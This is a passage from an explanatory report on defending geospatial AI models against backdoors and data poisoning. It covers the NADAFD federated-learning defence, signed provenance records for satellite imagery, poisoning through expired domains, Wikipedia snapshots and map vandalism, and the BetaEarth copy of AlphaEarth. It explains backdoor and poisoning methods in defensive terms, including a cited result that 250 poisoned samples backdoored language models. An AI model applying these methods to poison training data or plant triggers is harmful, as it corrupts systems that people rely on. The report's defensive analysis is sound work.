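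Speckle also makes honest updates more varied. A defence that looks for unusual updates may therefore reject honest participants or, with a looser threshold, let attackers through.

### The five steps of the radar defence

NADAFD repeats these steps in every round:

1. Each participant trains the model on its own images and sends its update.
2. The server applies a wavelet transform to each update and calculates the energy at every position in the result. It subtracts the lowest energy among the participants from the highest and marks the positions where this difference is unusually large.
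3. The server converts the marked positions into an image mask M and uses it to make altered training images, x′ = x · (1 + N) + ξ · T · M. Here x is a radar image, N is random speckle, T is the trigger pattern and ξ is its strength, set to 0.05. The server can keep a small public or synthetic radar dataset for this defensive work.
4. Participants train on the original and altered images, both with correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore speckle and triggers.
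5. The server gives each participant a score H, which rises if its update or its model's predictions have changed a lot since the previous round. It excludes the highest scores and weights the other updates in proportion to e^(−H), so a participant with a higher score has less influence.

The second step is harder to justify than it looks because it finds patterns among the weights, which may not match patterns in the radar images. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the mask does not show exactly where a trigger is.

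A bigger problem with the third step is that its formula contains the trigger pattern, which a real server would not know. Hou and colleagues do not explain how the server would obtain it. If they used the attacker's actual trigger in their tests, the results are too optimistic.

### Results with up to five malicious participants

The tests used the MSTAR dataset, which has 2,814 training images of ten vehicle types, such as tanks and bulldozers, and the OpenSARShip dataset, which has 1,200 of six ship types. Hou and colleagues divided each dataset unevenly among ten simulated participants, five of whom took part in each round. Between one and five of the ten were malicious. The malicious participants added a bright spot of 3 by 3 pixels to some of their images, blended it into the low frequencies and changed the labels.

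The table shows the results on MSTAR. Krum uses only the update closest to the others, and Median takes the middle value for each weight. FedID and Lockdown are recent defences designed for photographs.

| Method | Attack success, 1 of 10 malicious | Attack success, 2 of 10 | Attack success, 3 of 10 | Accuracy on clean images, 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85% | 96% | 99% | 84% |
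| Krum | 41% | 52% | 69% | 84% |
| Median | 35% | 47% | 66% | 85% |
| FedID | 11% | 19% | 27% | 86% |
| Lockdown | 9% | 16% | 25% | 86% |
| NADAFD | 3% | 6% | 10% | 88% |

NADAFD had the lowest attack success rate in every case and slightly higher accuracy than the other methods. With three attackers, 9% to 10% of marked vehicles still got the attacker's label according to the tables in Hou and colleagues' paper, although the text says at one point that the rate is below 3%. For four and five attackers, they report accuracy but no attack success rates.

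Another test removed parts of the defence one at a time. When the attackers poisoned every round on MSTAR, the full defence kept the attack's success rate to 9%. The rate rose to 25% without the wavelet comparison, 16% without the altered training images, and 15% without the scores. The wavelet comparison therefore helps, though the reason is unclear.

The comparison with other methods is less solid. The title of the paper that introduced FSBA, one of the rival defences, calls it a backdoor attack, and Hou and colleagues do not explain how they turned it into a defence. They also did not test an attacker who knows how the scores work. Because the score measures change from one round to the next, an attacker who sends similar poisoned updates every round might score well.

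In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that researchers usually test defences separately and against only a few attacks. They built a shared benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences, which would be a useful next test for NADAFD. One of its attacks, Neurotoxin, changes only weights that honest participants rarely alter, so later training rounds are less likely to erase the backdoor.

### Privacy or inspection

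NADAFD works only if the server can see each participant's update, and updates can reveal information about the images they were computed from. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. This keeps the server from using an update to study a participant's data, but also from finding out who sent a poisoned update. The server could not carry out steps 2 and 5 of NADAFD, in which it compares the participants' updates and scores each participant.

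Even with secure aggregation, the finished model can still leak some information about its training images. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes measuring this leakage in satellite-image models by testing how well an attacker can tell whether a particular image was in the training data.

A size limit is easier to combine with secure aggregation. In *RoFL*, participants report the size of their updates and the server uses the median to set the limit, so a few false reports have little effect. Each participant can then prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit without revealing the contents, although a malicious update that is small enough can still pass.

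How much privacy matters depends on the data. Agencies that all use public Sentinel-2 images have little reason to hide them. They could pool the images and let everyone inspect the labels, which would also make provenance checks possible. The case for federated learning is stronger for military radar, commercial imagery or field records that identify individual farmers. If the participants trust the server's operator more than they trust one another, letting the operator see individual updates may be a reasonable compromise.

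### Larger models

An update for the smaller version of Prithvi would be about as large as its 1.33-gigabyte weight file. Ten participants would upload about 1.3 terabytes in total over 100 rounds, the number used in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. That experiment reduced the traffic by sending one bit per weight, which lowered accuracy on NWPU-RESISC45 by only 0.3 percentage points. The server then receives little more than the direction of each change and the overall size of the update. Nobody has tested whether NADAFD would still work with so little detail.

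Backdoors in encoders are also harder to detect than backdoors in classifiers. *EmInspector* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied federated pre-training without labels, using everyday photographs. Malicious participants who only altered their images had little effect. Those who controlled their own training could plant a backdoor while keeping their encoder's weights and its embeddings of clean images close to normal, so defences that look for outliers failed.

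Qian and colleagues found that the backdoored encoders produced unusually similar embeddings for the same clean image. Their defence runs a few unlabelled images through every submitted encoder and looks for encoders whose embeddings cluster together. Ten images were enough in one set of tests. The defence is probably more useful for a geospatial foundation model than NADAFD, which needs labels, but it could produce false alarms because two honest agencies that map neighbouring regions with the same satellite may also train similar encoders.

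### Honest differences between regions

Most of these defences treat some kind of unusual behaviour as suspicious, yet participants in a global mapping project are meant to contribute different data. The images in Tan's experiment came from satellites and aircraft, covered different parts of the world and had resolutions from 25 centimetres to 25 metres. An agency with the only images of the Sahel will probably send an unusual update because its images contain information that the other participants' images lack.

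Hou and colleagues tested only a mild form of this problem, giving participants different mixes of vehicle types from the same image dataset. The most uneven mix raised NADAFD's attack success rate on MSTAR from 7% to 10%, and Krum's from 63% to 77%. They did not report how often NADAFD penalised honest participants. NADAFD's cut-off for the score is the 95th percentile. If the server calculates this from the five participants in a round, it will exclude one every time, even if all five are honest. Scoring participants against their own history could also penalise an honest mapping agency whose update changes sharply when the rainy season begins.

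*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences reject honest participants' updates, using general image and text datasets. It studied a form of federated learning that deliberately enlarges updates from participants for whom the model performs badly. A defence that filters updates by size rejected 22% to 36% of honest updates from the fifth of participants for whom the model performed worst. FUSE instead checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of known classes, using 20 trusted labelled examples per class. It rejected at most 10% of these honest updates and caught 86% to nearly 100% of the malicious ones.

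However, the theory behind FUSE assumes that each class looks the same everywhere and that participants differ only in how much they have of each. This is a poor assumption for satellite images. Maize on a large irrigated farm in Nebraska looks different from maize on a small mixed plot in Malawi, so the server would need trusted examples from both places. The assumption also doesn't apply to most foundation-model pre-training, which has no classes.

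*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that a participant wrongly identified as an attacker may lose its reputation, its payments and its place in later projects. In a mapping project, wrongly excluding an agency would also worsen the map for people in its region. Before excluding an agency, the server's operator could test its update on public images of the same region. If the result was unclear, an independent auditor could inspect the data at the agency's premises, which would keep the images private but cost far more than an automatic check.

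## Checking that training imagery is genuine

Agencies that train on public satellite images don't need to keep them secret, so they can check the images themselves before training. The most basic check is whether each file is identical to the one the space agency released. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, runs a free Traceability Service for images from its Sentinel satellites. The service keeps a public register of signed records, which anyone can compare with a downloaded file.

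### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length hash from a file of any size. The Traceability Service uses BLAKE3, which produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single pixel changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

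A hash is of little use if it comes from the same place as the file, because someone who swaps an image on a download site can also swap the hash next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The producer of the image has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. It writes a record m that contains the file's hash, and uses the private key to compute a signature s for that record. A user who downloads a file x then checks that

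Verify(public key, m, s) = true, and H(x) = the hash in m

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this record and that nobody has altered it since. A matching hash shows that the downloaded file is the one in the record. The user also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate links a key to a named organisation, but anyone can make a certificate for themselves, so the name is reliable only if a trusted body issued the certificate.

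### One Sentinel-2 image from creation to check

The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2023), the Copernicus programme's data portal, presented the traceability service at a workshop in June 2023. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives the technical details in an interface document, *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service ICD* (2024). Each record in the register, called a trace, describes one of four events: someone created a product, copied it, deleted it or declared it obsolete.

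In ESA's example, a Sentinel-2 image from 20 April 2023, the producer computes the BLAKE3 hash of the whole zip file when it creates the image. ESA recommends also hashing the image files inside, so that someone who downloads only one infrared band can still check it. The trace also contains the zip file's name and size, and the names and hashes of the files used to make the image. The producer signs the trace with a certificate from Copernicus and submits it. The service takes the producer's identity from its login, so a submitter cannot enter someone else's name.

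When an archive copies the image, it adds its own trace with the same hash. If it repackages the image in another format, the hash changes, and the new trace should list the original as an input. If ESA finds that an image was badly calibrated, it can mark the image as obsolete, give the reason and use these links to look up every registered product derived from it.

Suppose a researcher gets the image from a university's mirror, a server that holds copies of the official files. Without needing an account, the researcher can compute the hash and send it to the service with the file name, and the service reports whether the two match. If someone has renamed the file, the researcher can search by hash alone. Copernicus also provides a free program that checks whole folders and verifies the signatures.

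Verifying the signature is worth the extra effort because the service's yes-or-no answer is only as reliable as its server. According to ESA, the signature covers the product's name, size, hashes and inputs. It does not cover the type of event or the time, so an intruder on the server might be able to change a date but could not forge the signed description of an image.

### Capella's digest files and the SITH project

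Capella Space, an American company with its own radar satellites, includes a file of hashes with each order. According to Capella Space's *Digital signature digest file*, it contains a SHA-256 hash and an MD5 hash for every data and metadata file. Despite the file's name, the company describes no signature. The hash file comes in the same download as the images, so someone who altered the images before passing them on could also replace the hashes. A buyer who received the images through a reseller should therefore get the hash file directly from Capella and rely on the SHA-256 hash, since researchers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

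ESA's *SITH* (Satellite Image Authenticity) is a more ambitious project. An image may pass through dozens of companies before it reaches its final user, and SITH is meant to sign the data at each step so that the user can trace its history back to the satellite operator. It would also rate each company's trustworthiness from background checks and certifications. The signatures use hash functions instead of key pairs, partly because a powerful quantum computer could break the key pairs in common use. In March 2025 the project had an early interface design and a prepared software environment, but no test results.

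### What a matching hash cannot show

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a file since the producer signed it, but an insider could have altered the image before then. Comparing the image with one that another satellite took a few days earlier or later might expose the change, since the insider would probably control only one archive. Neither check would catch a trigger that someone had built on the ground, because the images of it would be genuine.

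The service also cannot check files that nobody has registered. It accepts products from outside Copernicus, such as those in the NASA archive used for Prithvi, but an authorised user would have to register them first.

ESA states that the service does not track how people use the images. If ESA marks an image as obsolete, the register shows which registered products are affected but not which models trained on it. A developer would have to keep a list of its training files and check it against the register from time to time.

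### Cropped and resampled images

Developers nearly always train on chips cut from the original files. A chip has a different hash from the tile it came from, even if its pixels are unchanged, so genuine and poisoned chips both fail to match the register.

To extend the check to chips, the developer would need its own signed record of each processing step. For one chip, the record could contain:

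- the name and hash of each original file
- the position of the chip within the tile
- the version of the processing program and its settings, such as the cloud limit
- the hash of the finished chip

An auditor could then download the originals, check their hashes, repeat the processing and compare the result with the developer's chip. The auditor should use the same version of the processing program as the developer, because different versions may round pixel values differently, which would change the hash of a genuine chip.

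At 32 bytes each, hashes for Prithvi's 4.2 million samples would take up only about 134 megabytes, a tenth of the size of the smaller model's weight file. An auditor could recreate a random selection of the samples instead of the whole dataset. If 1% of the samples were poisoned, recreating 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned sample. If only 250 were poisoned, which was enough to backdoor the language models that Souly and colleagues tested, the auditor would need to recreate about 50,000 samples, or 1.2% of the dataset, for the same chance.

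*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes similar records for language models. A record would contain the hashes of the datasets and the rules for sampling from them, along with the training code, software versions, settings, hardware and times of the run. The developer would sign it and tie it to the hash of the finished model file, so that nobody could attach an accurate record to an altered model. A dishonest developer could still sign a false record, so it matters that the auditor can repeat the steps.

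A search of preprints found no geospatial foundation model with a signed record of its training data. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since a developer could publish such a record on its own website without writing a paper. But the field also lacks more basic information. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers and found that 39% had released no weights. Its six recommendations include releasing weights under a named licence and separating the effects of data from those of model design, but not publishing hashes of the training data.

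Corley and colleagues also found that 94 of the 126 papers with pre-training data used a unique combination of data. The most popular named dataset appeared in only nine papers. One carefully checked dataset would therefore cover few models, and most developers would have to make their own records.

### Where poisoned data could enter

Geospatial models learn from more than official images, and the Traceability Service covers only a small part of what goes into them.

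| Source of training data | How poison could enter | What a check against the Copernicus register would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Official archive | An insider or intruder alters an image before the producer signs it | Nothing |
| Mirror of an archive | The host or an intruder replaces files | Any change to a registered file |
| Repackaged dataset | Whoever prepares it alters chips or labels | Nothing directly, but an auditor could recreate the chips from checked originals |
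| Captions and articles from the web | Someone edits a page or takes over a website | Nothing |
| Map labels from volunteers | Someone edits the map | Nothing |

Repackaged datasets are probably the most practical way for an attacker to affect fine-tuning, since the same person often supplies both the images and the labels. Recreating the chips would expose altered images, but to find false labels, a reviewer would have to compare the labels with the images or an independent map.

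### Expired websites and Wikipedia snapshots

Large datasets of captioned pictures often contain only captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of pictures, for $60.

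The researchers bought several expired domain names for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, but did so without poisoning any. They then replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

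After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their pictures. Checking the hashes stops the attack, but it also rejects pictures that websites have resized or recompressed for harmless reasons, which happens often. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving pictures. Satellite archives should have this problem much less, because a space agency has good reason to keep its files unchanged and Sentinel-2 file names include the version of the processing software.

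Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which matters more for geospatial models because AlphaEarth learned partly from Wikipedia articles tied to coordinates. Developers usually train on official snapshots, not on the live site. At the time of the study, software took a snapshot of the English Wikipedia twice a month and copied the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could have made a false edit to an article shortly before the software copied it. The snapshot would then have contained the false version even if editors corrected the article an hour later.

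Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in this way. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They conceded that limits on editing and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures. They suggested waiting a day before completing each snapshot. Editors would then catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after a five-minute wait.

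These figures describe conditions in 2022 and 2023, and maintainers have had time to respond since. But articles about remote places may have few regular readers, so a false edit about a small lake or forest could last longer than one about a capital city.

### Vandalised maps

The clearest real case of false map data reaching a product comes from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. On 10 August 2018, a user replaced the names of New York City and several of its landmarks with antisemitic and neo-Nazi terms, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). BuzzFeed News reported that volunteers corrected the city's name within hours.

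Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses, had copied the data before the correction. On 30 August, 20 days after the edit, users of Snapchat, Foursquare and the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike saw the antisemitic name on their maps. According to The Day's *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name*, Mapbox's software had held back more than 80 of the vandal's edits for human review, but one got through.

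People noticed this edit immediately because it was an offensive name on the map of a large city. False shapes are harder to spot. TechSpot reports that in 2010 a vandal invented a town called West Harrisburg and drew streets across farms and forests. A model trained with such a map as labels would learn that some fields are streets, even if the satellite images were genuine. A few false streets would have little effect on a large model, but an attacker could add them consistently wherever a certain feature appears, such as a particular type of greenhouse. The feature would then act as a trigger, and every image would pass a hash check because only the labels had changed.

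Some geospatial foundation models learn from maps. *GeoLink* (2025) combines satellite images with OpenStreetMap data. *OlmoEarth v1.2* (2026) uses maps only as targets, so the model learns to predict them from images and never receives them as input. Ai2's paper on the next version cites both OpenStreetMap and WorldCover, an official land-cover map. Map accuracy matters more when maps are targets, because the training program counts any difference between the model's prediction and the map as the model's mistake.

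A developer could reduce the risk by using a map snapshot that is several weeks old and applying all the corrections that volunteers have made since. It could also leave out places where OpenStreetMap and an official map disagree strongly, although this would remove some places where the volunteers are right and the official map is out of date.

### Watermarks in the data

People can lose an image's signature when they convert or share files because it is stored separately, whereas a watermark is part of the data itself. *Earth observation data provenance protection through self-recalibrated watermarking* (Pérez Gort and Cortesi, 2026) describes a watermark hidden in the last digits of stored measurements, where a small change does little harm.

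The watermarking software uses a secret key to choose which values will hold the watermark. It compares a leading bit of each chosen value with one bit of the watermark, then writes a 1 in a low-order position of the value if the bits differ and a 0 if they match. To read the watermark, the owner uses the key to find the same positions and reverses the comparison. Each watermark bit can be stored in several places, in which case the software takes a majority vote. The software can also move the marks later, for example if users start to need more precision in the values that hold them.

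Pérez Gort and Cortesi tested the method on a database of nitrogen dioxide levels and two vegetation indices, measures of plant cover computed from several bands. The data covered 11 areas in and around Italy from 2020 to 2024. The software found every marked value. Adding the watermark shifted the mean and standard deviation of the vegetation indices by at most 0.017, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1. As the team deleted or altered more of the marked values, from 20% to 80%, it could recover steadily less of the watermark, but adding new data did not affect recovery.

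The method treats any loss of the watermark as a sign of possible tampering, but legitimate processing of training data can also remove the watermark. Pérez Gort and Cortesi rate the watermark's usefulness as high after a change of file format, medium to high after cropping, medium after resampling, and low after computing an index from the original bands or merging data from several sources. These ratings are judgements, since the tests covered only deletion, alteration and insertion. A watermark in the original Sentinel-2 files might therefore not survive the resampling and merging that produced Prithvi's training data. For heavily processed data, Pérez Gort and Cortesi recommend signed products or processing records.

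Only someone with the secret key can read the watermark, so a researcher would have to ask the owner to check a file, which is less convenient than using the Traceability Service. A watermark is more useful to a data provider that wants to show that an unlabelled copy came from its archive.

### Screening images before training

A developer with no trustworthy record of where its images came from can only examine the images themselves. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) presents a detector for use before a foundation model is trained. ImageBind, an existing encoder with 1.2 billion parameters, computes an embedding of each image, and a simple classifier then labels the image as normal or poisoned.

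The training and first test used 500 ordinary photographs and 500 altered versions. The best classifier, a support vector machine, needed only 100 of these 1,000 images for training and classified the other 900 correctly. It also did best of the four classifiers on three larger sets of photographs and faces. The evaluation used 176,200 images in total.

The results provide little evidence about backdoors, because the "poisoned" images were adversarial examples. They cut an already trained classifier's accuracy from nearly 100% to 8%, but Gupta and Passerone did not add triggers or train a foundation model on the altered images, so it is unclear whether these images would do any harm as training data. The alterations were also fairly strong. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps on a 0-to-255 scale if the values run from 0 to 1. Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack limited its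 trigger to 8 steps.

The detector worked less well against the subtler Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model. This suggests that it mainly detects alterations like those in its training set. Gupta and Passerone propose combining several detectors for different attacks, but a developer cannot train a detector for a trigger that nobody has seen.

None of the tests used satellite images. ImageBind takes ordinary colour pictures, so the detector would miss a trigger hidden in infrared. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 42,000 clean samples in Prithvi's dataset. Discarding them would do little harm if they were a random selection, but they might be the most unusual images, such as salt flats or burning forests, which are especially important for training a global model.

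PatchSearch, an earlier method that Gupta and Passerone describe, fits the backdoor problem more closely. It trains a model on the suspect images, uses that model to find small patches that behave like triggers, and then retrains without the images that contain them. It needs no trusted data, but it finds only visible patches and requires a full round of training on data that may be poisoned.

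## BetaEarth: copying a closed model from its published embeddings

Checks on training data protect a model's users but don't stop outsiders from copying it. In 2026 Mikolaj Czerkawski of Asterisk Labs trained BetaEarth, an open model that imitates AlphaEarth, using only AlphaEarth's published embeddings and public satellite data.

He was free to do so because Google licenses the embeddings under CC-BY 4.0, which permits reuse with credit. BetaEarth carries the required credit, and Asterisk Labs' *Introducing BetaEarth* thanks the AlphaEarth team for opening the archive. The project is a lawful demonstration of what a copier could do. It is also a direct experiment on a geospatial foundation model, which is rare in this field.

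The scores come from the project's documentation, *BetaEarth*, which calls them preliminary and says the full paper is awaiting moderation at a preprint server. A search found no public response from Google.

### Training on pairs of images and embeddings

Czerkawski took his data from Major TOM, a community project that cuts public satellite data into tiles on a fixed grid. He used 49,991 tiles for training and about 12,500 more for validation and testing. Each tile is 1,068 pixels, or 10.68 kilometres, on a side, so the training set has about 57 billion pixels, each with one of Google's 64-number embeddings as its target. The training tiles cover about 5.7 million square kilometres and include only about 4% of the embeddings that Google publishes for a single year.

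The network receives four kinds of input for each tile:

- nine bands from the Sentinel-2 satellites as measured above the atmosphere
- the same nine bands after correction for the atmosphere
- two radar channels from the Sentinel-1 satellites
- ground elevation

Most versions also receive the date of the optical image. The network predicts an embedding p for every pixel, and the training program compares it with Google's embedding a. The documentation describes the loss as cosine similarity plus a tenth of the mean squared error, which amounts to

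L = (1 − cos(p, a)) + 0.1 · MSE(p, a)

If both embeddings have length 1, the second term is only a small multiple of the first, so the network learns almost entirely to match the embedding's direction. AlphaEarth's developers used nearly the same penalty between the teacher and student networks within their model.

The main version of BetaEarth has 105 million weights, compared with AlphaEarth's 480 million. Asterisk Labs reports that training took one to two days. Its documentation, *BetaEarth* (April 2026 version), calls for an A100, a data-centre GPU that anyone can rent. The computing cost would therefore not deter a copier. Google had already done most of the expensive work by producing the embeddings.

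### How close the copy came

Czerkawski tested BetaEarth on 6,250 tiles that it had not trained on. The average cosine similarity between its embeddings and Google's was 0.873, or an angle of about 29 degrees. He also trained classifiers on the embeddings to recognise types of land cover. The table shows some of the eight versions he released.

| Model | Cosine similarity to AlphaEarth | Angle | Land-cover accuracy |
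|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEarth, main version | 0.873 | 29° | 0.833 |
| BetaEarth, closest match | 0.883 | 28° | 0.836 |
| BetaEarth built on a large photo encoder | 0.873 | 29° | 0.840 |
| BetaEarth built on a small photo encoder | 0.862 | 30° | 0.836 |
| BetaEarth with three colour bands only | 0.834 | 33° | 0.823 |
| AlphaEarth itself | 1 | 0° | 0.856 |

An angle of 29 degrees is small compared with the roughly 90 degrees between two unrelated embeddings, but it is too large for the copy to pass as the original. The similarity also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.109, so a result one standard deviation below average would be about 40 degrees from the original.

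Part of the gap comes from BetaEarth's limited input rather than from limits on how well one network can imitate another. Google's embeddings summarise a whole year, while BetaEarth uses optical bands from a single date. An April image may show bare soil that will later grow maize or soybeans, and no student model could determine which from that image. Averaging BetaEarth's embeddings over several dates raised the similarity by up to 13 percentage points, with little further gain after about four images. Someone with more storage could train a copy on several dates from the start.

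The copy also works with much less input. The similarity is 0.817 with Sentinel-2 alone, 0.710 with radar alone, and still 0.541 with elevation alone. A similarity of 0.5 is weak evidence of copying, because a network can reach it from the shape of the terrain, without any data on what grows or stands there.

### Whether the copy kept 97% of the accuracy

Asterisk Labs says that BetaEarth retains 97% of AlphaEarth's land-cover accuracy, scoring 0.833 against AlphaEarth's 0.856. BetaEarth therefore makes 16% more mistakes, with an error rate of 16.7% compared with 14.4% for AlphaEarth.

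The copy's score relative to AlphaEarth's has stayed fairly stable as the tests grew. In the first version of the documentation, Czerkawski had tested only 200 tiles, on which the best copy scored 0.873 and AlphaEarth 0.889, a ratio of 98%. On the full test set, both scores fell by more than three points, but the same copy still reached 98% of AlphaEarth's score, and the main version reached 97%.

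Land-cover accuracy is a poor measure of how much a student model has copied, because the student can lose several degrees of similarity to Google's embeddings with almost no loss of accuracy. The version that uses only red, green and blue, without infrared, radar or elevation, scores 0.823, which is 96% of AlphaEarth's accuracy, though its embeddings are noticeably further from Google's. Across the table, a closer match hardly improves accuracy. The small photo encoder gives a worse match than the main version but a slightly better land-cover score.

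However, the three-band version was also trained on Google's embeddings, so its score has two possible explanations. Land cover may be easy enough to predict that any decent network scores about 0.82, or the embeddings may be such a good training signal that a network learns a great deal from them even with only three input bands. The documentation doesn't report the control needed to distinguish these explanations, which is the same network trained on the same tiles without AlphaEarth's embeddings and given the same test.

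It also describes the accuracy as "own-probe", meaning each model gets a classifier trained on its own embeddings. The accuracy therefore shows that BetaEarth's embeddings are useful, but not that they can replace Google's. A company that built a crop classifier on AlphaEarth's embeddings and then switched to a cheaper copy would want to keep that classifier. It is unknown whether the classifier would still work at an angle of 29 degrees, though testing it would take an afternoon.

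### Harder tests

AlphaEarth's developers, Brown and colleagues, have published a more demanding set of 15 tests drawn from 11 open datasets. The tests include identifying 39 kinds of tree in the United States and 24 crops in Canada, detecting changes in land use, and estimating evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants give off). Evapotranspiration would be an especially useful test of a copy, because most of the rival methods they tried did worse on it than guessing the average value everywhere. A copy that came close to AlphaEarth on this test would probably owe its success to AlphaEarth's embeddings.

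A second kind of test would evaluate the copy in a region it was not trained on. If test tiles lie close to training tiles, the copy can do well by memorizing what the region looks like. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) examines how well crop classifiers transfer between continents, using field records from AgriFieldNet and the official crop map of the United States. A copier could leave one continent out of the training tiles and run the same comparison there.

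Shared mistakes may be the best evidence of copying. Good models agree on easy pixels even when neither was copied from the other, but independent models are less likely to fail in the same places. In *TESSERA v2*, a study of the open model from Cambridge, AlphaEarth scored 0.236 at outlining Austrian crops, while three rival systems scored between 0.385 and 0.461. A student model that did as badly on those fields and confused the same crops would look much more like a copy than one that matched AlphaEarth on land cover.

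### What a teacher's outputs are worth

The control that BetaEarth lacks exists for another geospatial foundation model. In *TESSERA v2*, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 2 billion weights on about 14 billion pixel histories, each a year of optical and radar measurements of one 10-metre square. The teacher would take roughly 100 years on a single H100, a high-end GPU, to compute one year of embeddings for the whole world, so the team distilled it into four smaller students.

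The largest student has 44 million weights. It produces 128 numbers, and during training a small extra network converts these into a guess at the teacher's 1,024. The loss is

L = Σₖ (1 − cos(hₖ(first k numbers of s), t)), for k = 16, 32, 64 and 128

where s is the student's embedding, t is the teacher's and hₖ is the extra network for each length. Because even the first 16 numbers have to reproduce the whole teacher embedding, the student packs the most useful information at the front. Users can then cut the embedding short to save space.

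Ball and colleagues also trained a network of the same size and design without the teacher, using as much data as the teacher had used. The table shows the average score on AlphaEarth's 15 tasks, adjusted so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 44 million | 0.527 |
| Distilled from the teacher | 44 million | 0.593 |
| The teacher | 2 billion | 0.608 |
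| AlphaEarth, for comparison | 480 million | 0.560 |

Training on the teacher's outputs raised the small network's score by 0.066 points, closing about four fifths of its gap with the teacher. The distilled student also needed less data, using 1.2 billion pixel histories instead of 14 billion. For someone copying a model, needing less data may matter as much as the higher score.

It is not entirely clear which teacher was used for these scores. According to the model card for one of the students, geotessera's *TESSERA v2*, the paper tested students of a 1-billion-weight teacher. The paper reports a score of 0.584 for such a student, so the advantage over training from scratch would still be large.

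An outsider would probably gain less than 0.066. Ball and colleagues distilled their own model, so they could give the student the same satellite records as the teacher and compare its output with all 1,024 of the teacher's numbers at full precision. Czerkawski had only 64 numbers per pixel, each rounded to one byte, and some of the data that AlphaEarth takes in. The TESSERA result shows that a small network can learn things from good embeddings that it would not learn alone. How much BetaEarth learned from AlphaEarth in this way is still unknown.

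### What a copy offers that the archive does not

BetaEarth runs on any Sentinel image, on the user's own computer, and users can train its weights further. These features make an imperfect copy of AlphaEarth useful even though anyone can download AlphaEarth's yearly embeddings. Seth (2026), a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, describes the project as reverse engineering in *BetaEarth*, a post to a mailing list. Seth considers fine-tuning the main benefit and expects the project to be most useful for detecting change.

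*OlmoEarth* (2025) provides evidence that fine-tuning matters. It compared Ai2's open model with AlphaEarth's embeddings on five mapping tasks, and after fine-tuning, the open model beat the best result from the embeddings on all five. Users can't fine-tune Google's AlphaEarth without its weights.

A copy could also compete with the on-demand service announced in Google Maps Platform's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations*. BetaEarth accepts images from a single month or week, but it is a weak substitute. It was trained to predict the whole year's embedding from a single day's images, so it learned to ignore seasonal differences, while a customer who wants to see a harvest or a flood needs embeddings that capture changes within the year. Ball and colleagues show that the period an embedding covers can affect performance. On evapotranspiration, TESSERA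 v2 scored 0.51 with yearly embeddings and 0.69 with monthly ones from the same weights.

Earlier versions of the documentation gave three reasons for building BetaEarth: reproducing embeddings without Google's platform, auditing a closed model, and security research. They also warned that publishing embeddings "may not be a risk-free alternative" to publishing weights. The current version omits that sentence, though the results don't contradict it.

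The audit is the weakest of the three reasons, because a student may depend on its inputs in ways that its teacher does not. For example, withholding the date lowers the main version's similarity from 0.872 to 0.773, but a version trained without any dates reaches 0.875. The drop therefore results from how the main version was trained and is not evidence of how AlphaEarth uses dates.

An attacker might find the copy more useful than an auditor would. Someone planning to hide an illegal forest clearing can use Google's archive to check whether a disguise worked only once a year, after the fact. With a local model, they could test many disguises in advance. Nobody has tested whether a disguise that works against BetaEarth would also work against AlphaEarth.

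### Coarser numbers

Publishing less precise embeddings would probably do little to stop someone from copying the model. Google already rounds each number to a single byte, and BetaEarth's training still succeeded. Further rounding would probably not help much, because rounding errors differ from pixel to pixel and largely cancel out over billions of pixels.

Publishing fewer numbers per embedding would remove more information, but it would also lower performance. In TESSERA v2, the largest student model keeps 92% of its average score with only the first 16 of its 128 numbers, which take an eighth of the storage. A provider could give away the short version and charge for the full one, so that anyone copying the model from the short version alone would have less information to train on.

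However, the loss falls unevenly on honest users. In a preliminary version of the student, cutting the embedding to 16 numbers lowered the accuracy of African cropland mapping only from 0.854 to 0.840, but for evapotranspiration it lowered the share of variation that the model explained from 64% to 48%. The cut would most hurt scientists measuring something subtle, while 16 numbers would still be enough for someone who wanted to sell a basic land-cover map.

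### Added noise

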